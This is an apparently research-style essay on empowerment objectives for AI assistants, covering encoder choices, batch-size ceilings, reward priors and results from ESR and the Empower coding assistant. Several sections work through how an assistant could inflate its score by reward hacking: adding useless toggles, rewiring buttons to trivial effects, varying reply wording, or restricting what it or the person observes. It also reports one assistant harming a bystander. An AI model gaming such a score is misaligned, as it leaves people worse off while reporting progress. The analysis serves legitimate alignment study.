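An encoder with unlimited capacity would keep both the door and the lamp, and the assistant would face the full-state score of 4 bits. A real encoder has to economise. Suppose it has only 8 codes for the 16 states, and the person uses all 16 actions equally often. If each code covers two states, all 8 codes are equally likely, and the score is

$$H(Z) - H(Z \mid A) = \log_2 8 - 0 = 3 \text{ bits}$$

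where $Z$ is the code. The calculation never asks which states share a code. One encoder might use a code for each lamp colour and discard the door completely. Another might record whether the door is open and which of four pairs of colours the lamp shows. Both score 3 bits.

There are 2,027,025 ways to sort 16 states into 8 pairs. In 11,025 of them, about one in 184, whether the door is open can always be determined from the code. In 40,320, every code covers one state with the door open and one with it closed, so the code gives no information about the door. The contrastive loss is the same for every grouping, provided that $\phi$ has adapted to it, because the loss depends only on how often the later states in a batch share a code. Which grouping the encoder learns therefore depends on incidental details of the network's design and starting weights.

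Real encoders produce continuous vectors, so their limits are harder to state than a number of codes. ESR's vectors in the gridworld have 100 components, which is ample for describing a few blocks but not a city street.

The person's actual behaviour offers some protection. Suppose they open and close the door equally often but never touch the lamp. Their actions then carry 1 bit about the door and nothing about the lamp's colour, so an encoder that drops the door loses the whole score. Myers and colleagues rely on this when they claim that effective empowerment concerns the states a person wants to reach instead of every reachable state, and it is a real advantage over measuring potential empowerment. But the protection depends on what the person's actions currently affect, and the assistant can change that. If the assistant wires the door switch to the lamp as well, the lamp alone can carry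 the full bit.

### Other training objectives

In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) examined whether three objectives guarantee sufficient codes, meaning that an agent that sees only the codes can still learn the best behaviour. Their analysis assumes ideal conditions, with data from every state and perfectly accurate models, so an objective that fails under them can't be relied on in practice either. The table covers these three objectives and adds reconstruction, another common one.

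| What training asks of the codes | What they have to keep | What they may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next code from the current code and the action | Everything predictable | Fresh random noise |
| Predict a later code from the current code alone | Whatever the present predicts on its own | Differences that show only once you know the action |
| Rebuild the original observation | Whatever most reduces the rebuilding error | Details that contribute little to the error |
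| Identify the action from the codes before and after it | Enough to tell the actions apart | Much of what the actions did |

Only the first objective is sufficient for every reward function, but Rakelly and colleagues note that its codes also retain every predictable detail that no task needs. For an agent learning to act, surplus detail mostly takes up memory and training time. It affects an empowerment score more, because each surplus detail that the person's actions affect adds to the score.

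Leaving the action out of the prediction can make the encoder merge states that an agent needs to tell apart. Rakelly and colleagues give an example with four states and two equally likely actions. Two of the states have the same possible successors, so the current state alone predicts the same future for both, and the encoder can give them the same code. But an agent has to choose different actions in those two states to reach the reward. With the merged codes, the agent obtained half of the best possible return.

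A reconstruction objective usually measures error over the entire image. If the lamp tints all 10,000 pixels of a picture and the door latch occupies 20 of them, an encoder with limited capacity will represent the lamp rather than the latch. Static also adds to reconstruction error, whereas a prediction objective can ignore it. Reconstruction favours whatever takes up a lot of the image, regardless of what the person can control or wants.

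An inverse model learns to identify the action from the states before and after it. Its codes mostly filter out things the agent can't affect, such as the weather. This helps in measuring influence, though it can be a drawback elsewhere, since a self-driving car needs to represent a traffic light that it cannot change. The codes may not keep everything the agent can control, because once they identify the action, training gives the model no reason to encode the action's other effects.

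Suppose the left button opens a door if the person is in the hall and starts a fan if they are in the kitchen. The right button rings a bell in the hall and opens the oven in the kitchen. An encoder could give "door open" and "fan running" one code, and "bell ringing" and "oven open" another. The person's actions would still carry a full bit of information about the code, but the code would only record which button they pressed, not what happened. Rakelly and colleagues prove the general point with a similar example, in which the encoder merges two states where the same action has different results. They also show that requiring the codes to predict the immediate reward does not solve the problem.

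The inverse objective maximises $I(A; Z' \mid Z)$, where $Z$ and $Z'$ are the codes before and after the action. Effective empowerment over a learned outcome variable has the same formula, so training the encoder to maximise the score that the assistant maximises would train an inverse model. ESR avoids this by training its encoder on the matching task and using the difference of inner products only to reward the assistant.

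### The ceiling from batch size

Contrastive training can also understate influence. The usual estimate compares the score of the true pair with the average over the batch:

$$\log_2 \frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{x_i^\top y_j}} \le \log_2 N$$

The inequality holds because the true pair is one of the $N$ terms in the sum, so the fraction cannot exceed $N$. Picking one item out of 8 can demonstrate at most 3 bits, however good the encoder is. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses batches of 256, which limits the estimate to 8 bits. Ten button presses, each a choice among four buttons, can carry 20 bits, and measuring all 20 this way would take a batch of more than a million.

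Small batches also weaken the incentive to keep a second feature. In the door-and-lamp example, with a batch of 8, an encoder that keeps the full state would average 2.59 bits on this estimate, and one that keeps only the lamp would average 2.25. Dropping the door lowers the estimate by about a third of a bit, although the door carries a full bit, because the lamp's colour alone is often enough to pick the right state out of eight. With a batch of 256, dropping the door lowers the estimate by nearly the full bit.

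The ceiling does not apply to ESR's reward or to the final scores of Song and colleagues, because both subtract one raw inner product from another without dividing by a batch average. These differences can still be inaccurate. Song and colleagues report an average of −0.094 bits for an agent's failed attempts to type a username or password, although true mutual information is never negative. They attribute this to approximation error and advise caution in treating the scores as absolute quantities.

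### An assistant that chooses what to see

In ESR, the person and the assistant use the same description of the state. Myers and colleagues list this among the method's limitations and warn that an assistant able to restrict the information in its own observations could hack the reward.

They give no example, but suppose a person always opens the door if it is closed and closes it if it is open. An observer who can see the door knows in advance what the person will do, so the action carries 0 bits. Now suppose the assistant looks away until the person has acted, then looks back. Given what it saw beforehand, opening and closing were equally likely, and the action determines the door's final position, so the measured influence is 1 bit. Although the person has gained nothing, the assistant has earned the extra reward by knowing less about the present.

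If the assistant instead restricts the later observation by pointing its camera at the lamp, the door disappears from the outcome variable, and the encoder cannot recover what the camera did not record. Myers and colleagues plan to test ESR where the assistant sees only part of the human's state. Their published experiments gave both agents the full state, so they do not show how often either kind of hacking would arise.

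### Empower: a program's text as the state

The choice of outcome seems easy for text, because the state can be everything written so far. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) defines the state this way to train coding assistants. The assistant proposes text, and the programmer accepts or rejects it and then writes a little more.

Their method, Empower, starts from the observation that coding assistants often write too much and guess wrongly about what the programmer intends. It trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make:

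1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate the probability of the text that actually followed, adding one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
3. Find the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that continuation and then stop.

In symbols, with $\ell_{1:n}$ for the text before the cut and $\hat\pi$ for the language model, the chosen length is the largest $i$ for which

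$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta$$

The simulations used $\eta = 0.32$, which corresponds to a probability of about 80%. The language model received the program so far but not the problem the program was meant to solve.

The link to empowerment is a one-step version of the effective objective, with a discount factor of 0. It considers only the next token the programmer writes, $A$, and the future text, $\ell^+$:

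$$I(A; \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) = H(A \mid \ell_{1:n}) - H(A \mid \ell^+, \ell_{1:n}) \le H(A \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

Ellis and colleagues use the right-hand side as an upper bound and estimate it from the probability of the text the programmer wrote. If the text is predictable, the bound is low, and the programmer loses little influence by letting the assistant write it.

In this setting the bound is exact. The programmer can only add text, so the future text contains the token they wrote and leaves no uncertainty about $A$. An outcome variable that records every action therefore counts the full entropy of any unpredictable choice. If a programmer is equally likely to call a variable `count` or `total`, the choice counts as 1 bit, and so does a choice between two equally likely algorithms, one of which is far too slow.

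Ellis and colleagues trained an assistant on 4,138 competitive programming problems, each with one attempted solution by the language model Gemma-3-27B. A language model also played the programmer in the main tests, adding up to 10 tokens per turn for at most 50 rounds. The table shows how many of 554 new problems the programmer and assistant solved together. The baselines were untrained assistants, with or without a cap on suggestion length, and assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length.

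| Simulated programmer | Assistant | With Empower | With the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower had the highest success rate in all six pairings, though its lead in the fifth row is no larger than the standard errors, which are around 2 percentage points. It also came first on a measure that discounts each success by the amount the programmer had to read and write.

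Eighteen people then tried Empower against an untrained assistant with suggestions capped at 20 tokens. Neither they nor the researcher knew which was which. Fourteen of them, or 78%, said they would enjoy using Empower more ($p = 0.015$). Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the baseline's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from Empower. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with the baseline's 333, and its suggestions were roughly half as long. More people also rated Empower's suggestions as more relevant, but that difference was not significant.

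These are good results for an assistant that stops when it is unsure. They are weaker evidence about empowerment as an outcome measure, because none of the baselines stopped at uncertain points for a reason unrelated to empowerment. Empower also learns from a fixed collection of programs and is never trained by trial and error to raise a score, so it had no opportunity to find cosmetic effects.

### When a rewording counts as a new outcome

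A program's text determines what the program does, but in ordinary language many sentences can describe the same situation. A measure that treats each string as its own outcome will count all of these sentences as different outcomes. Song and colleagues use an encoder to reduce this problem. They start with a pretrained text-embedding model, which tends to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. A small network compresses each vector to 32 numbers. The contrastive training is then much like ESR's, but it uses the language agent's own actions instead of a person's.

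The test of varied wording used two text games, a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A small language model described every state in a fresh way, so an empty rod might be "barren" in one description and "completely vacant" in another. The table compares the method with an estimator that counts how often each action leads from one exact state to another. On the original descriptions, its estimate serves as the reference value.

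| Average estimate, in bits | Gridworld | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, original format | 0.134 | 0.295 |
| Embeddings, original format | 0.149 | 0.223 |
| Counting, reworded | 0.011 | 0.082 |
| Embeddings, reworded | 0.155 | 0.025 |

The embeddings worked despite rewording in the gridworld but lost most of the signal in the Tower of Hanoi. However, the Tower of Hanoi results are hard to reconcile with each other. Song and colleagues' average for the reworded version is 0.27 bits too low, but elsewhere they give a typical error of only 0.127 bits per state.

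It may seem odd that rewording lowered the scores, when new strings ought to look like new outcomes. The counting method probably fails because almost every sentence occurs only once, so it never sees two different actions from the same starting description. With unlimited data, random rewording would leave the score unchanged. To see why, split a text into its meaning $M$ and its wording $W$:

$$I(A; M, W) = I(A; M) + I(A; W \mid M)$$

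If a random process picks the wording independently of the action, the last term is zero. Rewording adds to the score only if the action affects the wording and the outcome variable preserves the difference.

An assistant can easily satisfy the first condition. Suppose a person has four equally common ways of asking for a file. The assistant opens the same file each time but replies to each phrasing with a different sentence. The wording of the reply then carries 2 bits about which phrasing the person used, although the meaning of the result carries 0.

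Whether the second condition holds depends on the encoder. A pretrained embedding might place the four greetings close together, but contrastive training would then tend to separate them, because the greeting identifies the request. Such training is hard to avoid because it also makes the estimates more accurate. In the reworded gridworld, adjusting a small part of the embedding model reduced the error from 0.107 to 0.056 bits.

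Something similar happened in τ-bench, a customer-service test in which agents use software tools to handle requests, although nobody was trying to raise the score. The three models that Song and colleagues tried succeeded in only 3–7% of attempts at its retail tasks. The smaller models made up many different invalid tool calls, which produced varied error messages, and they scored higher on empowerment than the largest model. The estimator detected a real dependence, since the calls did affect which messages came back.

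## How an assistant can raise the score through inconsequential effects

The assistant's policy is part of the channel being scored, so changing the policy changes what effect each of the person's actions has. The same person in the same place can therefore get very different scores under two different policies.

### A board of useless toggles

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this fact to prove that maximising capacity can leave a person unable to reach any of their goals. In their example, a person stands in a hub with $N$ rooms leading off it and a board of $m$ two-way toggles. Each possible goal is to enter one particular room, so the toggles are useless to the person. The person has a "go" button for each room and a "flip" button for each toggle, and can also wait. The assistant can activate either the go buttons or the flip buttons, but not both. A person who enters a room stays there.

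Take 4 rooms, 7 toggles and 3 steps. The world is deterministic, so capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories. If the assistant activates the board, each step has 8 possible results: one of the 7 toggles flips, or nothing changes. Every sequence of results is a different trajectory, because comparing one state with the next shows which toggle flipped. The count is

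$$8 \times 8 \times 8 = 512, \qquad \log_2 512 = 9 \text{ bits}$$

If the assistant activates the rooms instead, the person can enter any of the 4 rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hub throughout:

$$4 \times 3 + 1 = 13, \qquad \log_2 13 \approx 3.70 \text{ bits}$$

An assistant that maximises capacity will activate the board, which puts all four rooms out of reach. The other policy would have let the person enter any room in a single step.

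In general, the board scores $T \log_2(m+1)$ bits over $T$ steps and the rooms score $\log_2(NT+1)$. The board scores higher whenever

$$(m+1)^T > NT + 1$$

This holds for any number of steps if toggles outnumber rooms ($m \ge N+1$), and fewer toggles are often enough. With 4 rooms and 5 steps, a single toggle gives 32 trajectories against 21.

The board's lead over the rooms has no upper limit. With 7 toggles, each extra step adds 3 bits to the board's score, whereas the rooms' score grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Over 30 steps, the board scores 90 bits and the rooms score 6.92. Adding toggles also widens the lead. With 63 toggles, the board would score 18 bits over three steps, while the rooms would stay at 3.70.

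Whole trajectories are a generous choice of outcome variable, but the ranking is the same if only the final state counts.

| Outcome variable | Board active | Rooms active |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | 512 outcomes, 9 bits | 13 outcomes, 3.70 bits |
| Final state | 64 outcomes, 6 bits | 5 outcomes, 2.32 bits |
| Final location only | 1 outcome, 0 bits | 5 outcomes, 2.32 bits |

Only the last row favours the rooms, and choosing that outcome variable requires a designer who already knows that the board doesn't matter.

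These scores are all for the starting state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a deployed assistant would sum the scores of every state it visits, which can change the ranking. Here, summing would widen the gap, because a person who has entered a room can't affect anything further and that state scores 0, while a person stuck at the board scores 9 bits at every step.

### When useful and useless effects compete

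The proposition shows that such an environment exists for any number of rooms, toggles and steps, but not how common such environments are. The result also depends on the assistant having to choose between the two sets of buttons. If a third policy activated both sets, and the episode ended when the person entered a room, there would be 804 trajectories, or 9.65 bits. An assistant that maximises capacity would then choose this policy, and the person could go wherever they liked.

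The useless effects do harm here only if they compete with useful ones, but when they do, they can easily add more to the score. The four rooms add only 0.65 bits to the board's 9. If the assistant could disconnect the rooms and connect two more toggles instead, the score would rise to 9.97 bits, so it would do so. Real assistants face similar trade-offs because their time is limited and their encoders have limited capacity.

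Capacity rules out some useless effects. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that operates four doors. One door is too small for the person, and another leads to the same place as a third, so opening either adds nothing to the score. A new variable raises the score only if it provides information about the person's action that the existing outcome does not. The score also cannot exceed the entropy of the actions, so once the outcome fully identifies every action, further effects cannot raise it, whether they are useful or cosmetic.

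### Making idle things respond

The simplest way to gain bits is to make something respond to the person when it did not before. When the board is active, neither waiting nor pressing any of the four go buttons does anything. If the assistant gave each go button its own chime, every step would have 12 distinguishable results instead of 8. The three-step score would rise from 9 bits to 10.75, even though the rooms would still be shut.

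An assistant can also make existing responses easier to tell apart. Suppose a button switches a lamp between dim red and dim orange, and the encoder confuses the two colours 10% of the time. The lamp's capacity is then 0.53 bits. If the assistant brightens the lamp and the error rate falls to 0.1%, the capacity rises to 0.99 bits, although the person still can't do anything new. An assistant that works with text could do the same by exaggerating the differences between its replies.

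Important effects are often noisy, which reduces how much they add to the score. Suppose a person presses "warmer" and "cooler" equally often, and an old boiler responds correctly 80% of the time. The room's temperature then carries 0.28 bits of information about which button the person pressed. Repairing the boiler so that it responds correctly 95% of the time would raise this to 0.71 bits. Wiring up a light that always shows which button the person pressed would give the full 1 bit, so an assistant maximizing the score with time for only one job would install the light.

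The assistant would then have no reason to go back to the boiler. The light already shows which button was pressed, so the temperature adds no information, and the score stays at 1 bit whether the boiler works perfectly or not at all. A sensor that records every action causes the same problem, but here the assistant has created the record. The problem affects effective empowerment as well as capacity, because the person actually presses both buttons.

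These examples follow from the definitions, but whether a learning assistant would find such opportunities depends on what it can control and how it explores.

### Interfering with what the person observes

Changing what someone observes can also change the score. The toggle-board result does not cover this, because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that everyone observes the full state. The closest theorem is in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025). In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share one reward function, which only the person knows at first. In the paper's version, each sees only part of the world.

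Under one definition, an assistant's action interferes with observations if another available action has the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but gives the person a strictly more informative observation. One observation is strictly more informative than another if you could produce the second by processing the first, but not the other way round.

It can be proved that in some games every optimal pair of policies requires the assistant to interfere. In one example, a person asks for a list of ten versions of a software package. Only some versions work with the rest of the system, and the assistant knows which but has no way to tell the person. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions, so that the person can trust the list and still choose well.

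The assistant doesn't need to interfere if it has no private information or can send the person unlimited messages. The need also disappears under a broader definition that compares whole policies. If the person knows that the assistant always hides incompatible versions, the shortened list tells them which versions are compatible, so shortening it doesn't make it less informative.

Interference can also help a person who makes mistakes. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model called Boltzmann rationality, in which a person chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{value}}$, so better options are more likely but not certain to be chosen. In their example, one of two command-line flags is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal chance. A full manual lists the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better flag. At $\beta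 = 1$ the person earns 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, because a person who learns from the manual that the better flag is worth only 1 chooses more carelessly.

These results all concern an assistant with the same goals as the person, so they don't directly apply to one that maximises empowerment. In the package example, the result can even reverse. Suppose all ten versions are available, three are compatible, and the outcome variable is which version ends up installed. The full list gives ten outcomes, or 3.32 bits. Hiding seven versions leaves four outcomes, counting "nothing installed", or 2 bits. An assistant that maximises capacity would therefore leave the incompatible versions on the list, even though hiding them would help the person.

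The shared reward also limits how much the assistant in the theorem will interfere. In a simulated shopping task, Emmons and colleagues found that when the assistant had no private information, interfering only lowered the reward, and that too much interference lowered it even when the assistant had some. An empowerment objective does not include this reward. If pointing a camera elsewhere raises the measured influence, the assistant has a reason to do it, whether or not the person benefits. This is an inference from the objective; Emmons and colleagues do not prove it.

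### Training the encoder and the assistant together

In ESR, the method from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the encoder trains on experience the assistant helps produce, so the assistant can also influence which differences count as outcomes.

For a simple model of how this can go wrong, suppose a person presses each of two buttons equally often, and the assistant connects the buttons to either a door or a lamp. The door and the lamp each have two states, and whichever one the assistant leaves unconnected changes at random. The encoder has room to represent only the door or the lamp, not both.

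Let $q$ be the share of recorded steps in which the assistant connected the lamp. On average, a recorded step then carries $q$ bits about the lamp's next state and $1-q$ bits about the door's. If $q$ is above one half, the encoder does better on its matching task by keeping the lamp. Connecting the lamp then earns the assistant 1 bit, while connecting the door earns nothing. The assistant therefore connects the lamp more often, which raises $q$ and makes keeping the lamp even more advantageous for the matching task.

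If $q$ starts below one half, the same process settles on the door. The result depends on what the assistant happened to do early in training, not on which object matters to the person. A real building contains far more trivial things like the lamp than important things like the door, so a process that settles on one by chance will probably settle on something trivial. Keeping old experience in the training data slows the drift. A larger encoder could represent both objects and avoid settling on only one, but an assistant scored on everything has the full-state problem instead.

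Joint training also makes progress hard to measure. A rise in the score from one round to the next may mean that the person has gained influence, or only that the encoder now distinguishes more of the effects they already had.

A designer could instead train the encoder once and then freeze it. This would stop the drift and make scores from different rounds comparable, but the encoder could never learn distinctions it had missed in training. If its training data came from a house where the door was always jammed, it may represent an open door and a closed one by nearly the same vector, and freeing the door would then barely raise the assistant's score.

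A frozen encoder's errors also go uncorrected while the assistant trains. By trial and error, the assistant may reach situations unlike any in the original data, where the estimates are unreliable, and keep returning to those where the error raises its score. Joint training offers some protection because it adds these situations to the data, so the next round of training can correct the estimates.

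One compromise would be to freeze only $\psi$, the part of ESR that represents later states, and keep training the two parts that predict them. This would hold the outcome variable constant while keeping the predictions up to date, but the blind spots would remain.

This comparison rests on reasoning rather than an experiment. Myers and colleagues describe only joint training. Ellis and colleagues' coding method uses a fixed language model, but it involves no trial and error through which an assistant could exploit that model's mistakes.

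### A person who ignores the toggles

The toggle-board result concerns potential empowerment, whereas effective empowerment depends on what the person actually does. Someone who wants to enter a room presses that room's go button and never touches the flip buttons. If only the board is active, the go button does nothing, so the person's actions transmit no information, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out. If the rooms are active and the four goals are equally likely, the first press transmits 2 bits. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment would therefore open the rooms.

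This is a serious objection to applying the proposition to methods like ESR, but the protection is only partial.

One way around this is to attach trivial effects to the buttons the person already uses, as with the door switch wired to the lamp. Suppose the assistant rewires the go buttons so that each one flips a toggle instead of opening a room. The first press still transmits 2 bits, because the toggle that flips shows which button the person pressed, so four useless toggles score the same as four working rooms.

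An assistant can also add bits to the score by making an outcome depend on incidental variation in people's behavior, such as their timing, the route they take across a room, or the way they phrase a request.

The protection also fails if the person starts trying things at random, as people tend to do when nothing works. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, use this tendency in a method for training interfaces, such as one that turns hand gestures into commands. They assume an unintuitive interface makes people's commands noisier, because people get confused, act randomly under time pressure, or keep trying different commands to see what works. In their study, 12 people used a mouse whose movements were rotated by software at an unknown angle. At first, people often moved away from the target, overshot it repeatedly, or got stuck at the edge of the screen.

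The Boltzmann model gives the same result in an extreme form. When only the board is active, none of the 12 available actions brings the person closer to a room, so all of them have equal value and the person chooses among them at random. Seven of the actions flip a toggle and five do nothing. The information that each press carries about the next state is

$$\tfrac{7}{12} \log_2 12 + \tfrac{5}{12} \log_2 \tfrac{12}{5} \approx 2.62 \text{ bits}$$

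Over three presses this comes to 7.85 bits. With the rooms active, a nearly perfect chooser transmits about 2 bits on the first press and nothing afterwards, because they are already in the room they wanted. Effective empowerment is now higher with the board too, because the board has left the person with nothing useful to do. This model of behaviour is not unusual, since Myers and colleagues assume a Boltzmann-rational person in their own theorem, though real people would probably give up at some point.

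Reddy and colleagues try to discourage confusing interfaces by adding a second term to the score. With $X$ for the person's command, $S$ for the current state and $S'$ for the next one, they maximise

$$I(S; X) + I(X; S' \mid S) = H(X) - H(X \mid S, S')$$

The first term on the left falls when commands become noisier in a given state, but the second term can rise by the same amount, leaving the sum unchanged. For the person pressing buttons at random, the first term is 0 and the second is 2.62 bits, so the total is the same as before. The extra term penalises noise only to the extent that the interface doesn't pass it on, and the board passes on most of it.

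### What trained assistants have done

The published experiments with assistants trained to raise a person's empowerment do not report that the assistants inflated their scores by producing trivial effects. Du and colleagues, Myers and colleagues, and Ellis and colleagues all describe limitations of their methods, but not this one.

The closest failures are of other kinds. Du and colleagues' lunar lander hovered instead of landing, but the positions that stayed within reach were real ones that a player might have wanted. Reddy and colleagues trained the rotation of the mouse to raise their information score, and for most participants it settled at either no rotation or a full reversal. People find a reversed mouse fairly easy to use, but the result does show, in a trained system with real users, that an information score can favour a mapping that does the opposite of what the hand indicates.

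Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants on one user's effective empowerment in small grids that the user shared with a bystander. In 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, the bystander had less empowerment than if the assistant had moved at random. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. The harm fell on the bystander, whose empowerment the objective did not count. Yang and colleagues do not report that the user's own score rose through effects that were useless to the user.

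The absence of reported cases is only weak evidence that assistants would avoid this behaviour, because the grids and kitchens in these tests had few trivial effects to exploit. A better test would let an assistant choose between rooms and toggles, train the encoder at the same time as the assistant, and record how many of their goals the person can still reach as the empowerment score rises.

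## When bits of influence are worth something to the person

A rising score matters to the person only if it brings them more of what they want. Two theorems support this link by setting a minimum on a person's reward in terms of their influence. Both assume that the person is as likely to care about any one state of the world as about any other.

### The average person's reward

The older theorem is in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. It starts from a reward prior, which can describe a population of people or uncertainty about one person's goals. Everyone is Boltzmann-rational with the same $\beta$, and $J$ is the discounted reward they earn on average alongside the assistant, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, then

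$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

with empowerment in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats). For a person with $\beta = 5$, one bit of effective empowerment guarantees an average reward of at least 0.45. With $\beta = 10$ it guarantees only 0.23, even though that person chooses better.

The theorem assumes a prior in which a fixed amount of reward is divided among all the states and every way of dividing it is equally likely. It also assumes that the person could eventually reach any state.

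The proof relies on the person's reward function. If no choice is permanent, the direct effect of a button press eventually disappears. The press can still help predict a state in the distant future, because the reward function behind it continues to shape what the person does. The press therefore carries no more information about the distant future than about the reward function. A Boltzmann-rational person's action reveals their reward function only to the extent that they favour some actions over others, and Myers and colleagues bound that extent in terms of the reward the person earns.

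The inequality can fail over short horizons. Someone with $\beta$ near 0 presses four working buttons at random and transmits 2 bits to the next state, while the right-hand side is close to 0. A long horizon fixes this but weakens the result. The assumptions keep total discounted reward between 0 and 1 however far ahead the person looks, so a press whose effects fade makes less difference to that total as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A person with a fixed $\beta$ then chooses almost at random, and the bits on the left shrink towards zero, leaving only a weak lower bound on the right-hand side. Myers and colleagues do not discuss this, or how close to 1 the discount factor must be. Their experiments used 0.9, which gives a horizon of about ten steps.

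The argument doesn't cover permanent choices, which are often the ones people care about most. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family who decide to have a child. The family will have fewer options for holidays, but nobody would want an assistant to hinder them.

### Choosing the best skill for a new reward

Research on skill discovery had already connected information with reward in a different way. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) studied agents that maximise the mutual information between a skill and the states it visits. They proved that the average of these skills' state distributions is the best starting point for adapting to the worst possible reward function. The proof assumes that the agent can adjust its distribution over states directly, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change.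 They call this model of learning idealised.

The skills themselves do less well. Eysenbach and colleagues show that, barring coincidences, there are at most as many distinct skills as states. A world with 10 states and 4 actions would therefore have at most 10 distinct skills, but up to about a million different behaviours could each be the best for some reward.

Ji and colleagues prove a bound for a simpler kind of adaptation, in which the agent just picks one of its existing skills. Skill $z$ leads from the starting state to a later state $s_+$ with probability $p(s_+ \mid z)$. Each state then receives a random reward, drawn independently:

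$$r(s_+) \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{1}{b(s_+)}\right)$$

Here $b$ is a reference distribution over states, usually uniform. The agent sees the rewards and picks the skill with the highest expected reward. The adaptation objective is what it earns on average over draws:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_z\, \mathbb{E}_{s_+ \sim p(\cdot \mid z)}[r(s_+)]\Big]$$

To apply this to an assisted person, read the skills as the courses of action open to them in the world as the assistant has arranged it, and the reward as what they turn out to want. Theorem 4.3 is then

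$$J \ge \frac{I(Z; S_+)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.80$$

with information in nats. Each bit guarantees at least 0.34 units of reward. One unit is the standard deviation of the reward from spending equal time in every state.

The proof has two steps. The first compares a single skill with the average of all of them. The best skill is at least as good as the better of these two, and both have an average reward of zero over draws, so $J$ is at least half the typical size of the gap between them. The gap is Gaussian, and its standard deviation is the length of the vector

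$$u_z = \frac{p(\cdot \mid z) - \bar p}{\sqrt{b}}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average distribution over later states. Half the mean absolute value of such a Gaussian is $\lVert u_z \rVert / \sqrt{2\pi}$. This holds for every skill, so $J$ is at least the root-mean-square length of these vectors divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$.

The second step shows that mutual information is at most $c$ times the same root-mean-square length. It uses standard inequalities between measures of how far apart two distributions are. Skills that carry many bits must therefore have long vectors, which mean large differences in reward.

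The minimum can be far below what the agent gets. Suppose each of $K$ skills leads reliably to its own target, and only the targets count as states.

| Targets | Information | Guaranteed reward | Actual expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.69 | 2.06 |
| 16 | 4 bits | 1.37 | 7.06 |

In their own calculations, Ji and colleagues also find that the bound becomes looser as the number of targets grows, and that it is looser when the agent has only weak control over which target it reaches.

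### A prior under which nothing is cosmetic

Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, calls a prior of this form white noise, because the reward at each state is independent of the reward at every other, and describes it as very agnostic. It is a reasonable starting point for an agent preparing for unknown tasks, but a strong claim about what a person values.

The door and the lamp with 8 colours together have 16 possible states. If each state has an independent value, then on average the door alone accounts for 1/15 of the variation in value between states, the lamp's colour alone accounts for 7/15, and the remaining 7/15 depends on the combination of door and colour. On average, a person with such values cares seven times as much about the lamp's colour as about whether they can get out of the house, simply because the lamp has more settings.

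Under such a prior, every difference between states matters to somebody, and how much it matters depends only on how many states it involves. Even the board of useless toggles becomes a good thing to give people, since a person is as likely to want a particular pattern of toggles as a particular room. The uniform prior in Myers and colleagues' theorem has the same symmetry. They note that other priors would need a correction term to favour states that people are more likely to want, but they don't derive one.

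Ollivier describes other priors. One makes rewards smooth, so that states which tend to follow one another have similar rewards. Another puts all the reward on a single random goal state. A third puts positive and negative rewards on several random states and, with suitable scaling, approaches white noise as the number of states grows. He recommends mixing several priors in the hope of covering the real tasks. That is sensible if you have no information about the tasks, but an assistant's designer usually has some.

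### Splitting a state in two

Without the variance $1/b$, the theorem's result would depend on how finely someone had described the world.

Ji and colleagues illustrate this with two states. The reference distribution gives each a weight of 1/2, so each reward has a variance of 2. A skill that spends shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of its time in the two states earns a reward with variance $2p_1^2 + 2p_2^2$. Now split each state into two halves, and suppose every skill divides its time equally between them. Each of the four new states has a weight of 1/4 and a reward variance of 4, so the variance of the skill's reward is

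$$4\left[2\left(\tfrac{p_1}{2}\right)^2 + 2\left(\tfrac{p_2}{2}\right)^2\right] = 2p_1^2 + 2p_2^2$$

The split changes nothing, as it should, because it doesn't let the person do anything new. If every state had a reward variance of 1 regardless of its weight, the split would have halved the variance of the skill's reward.

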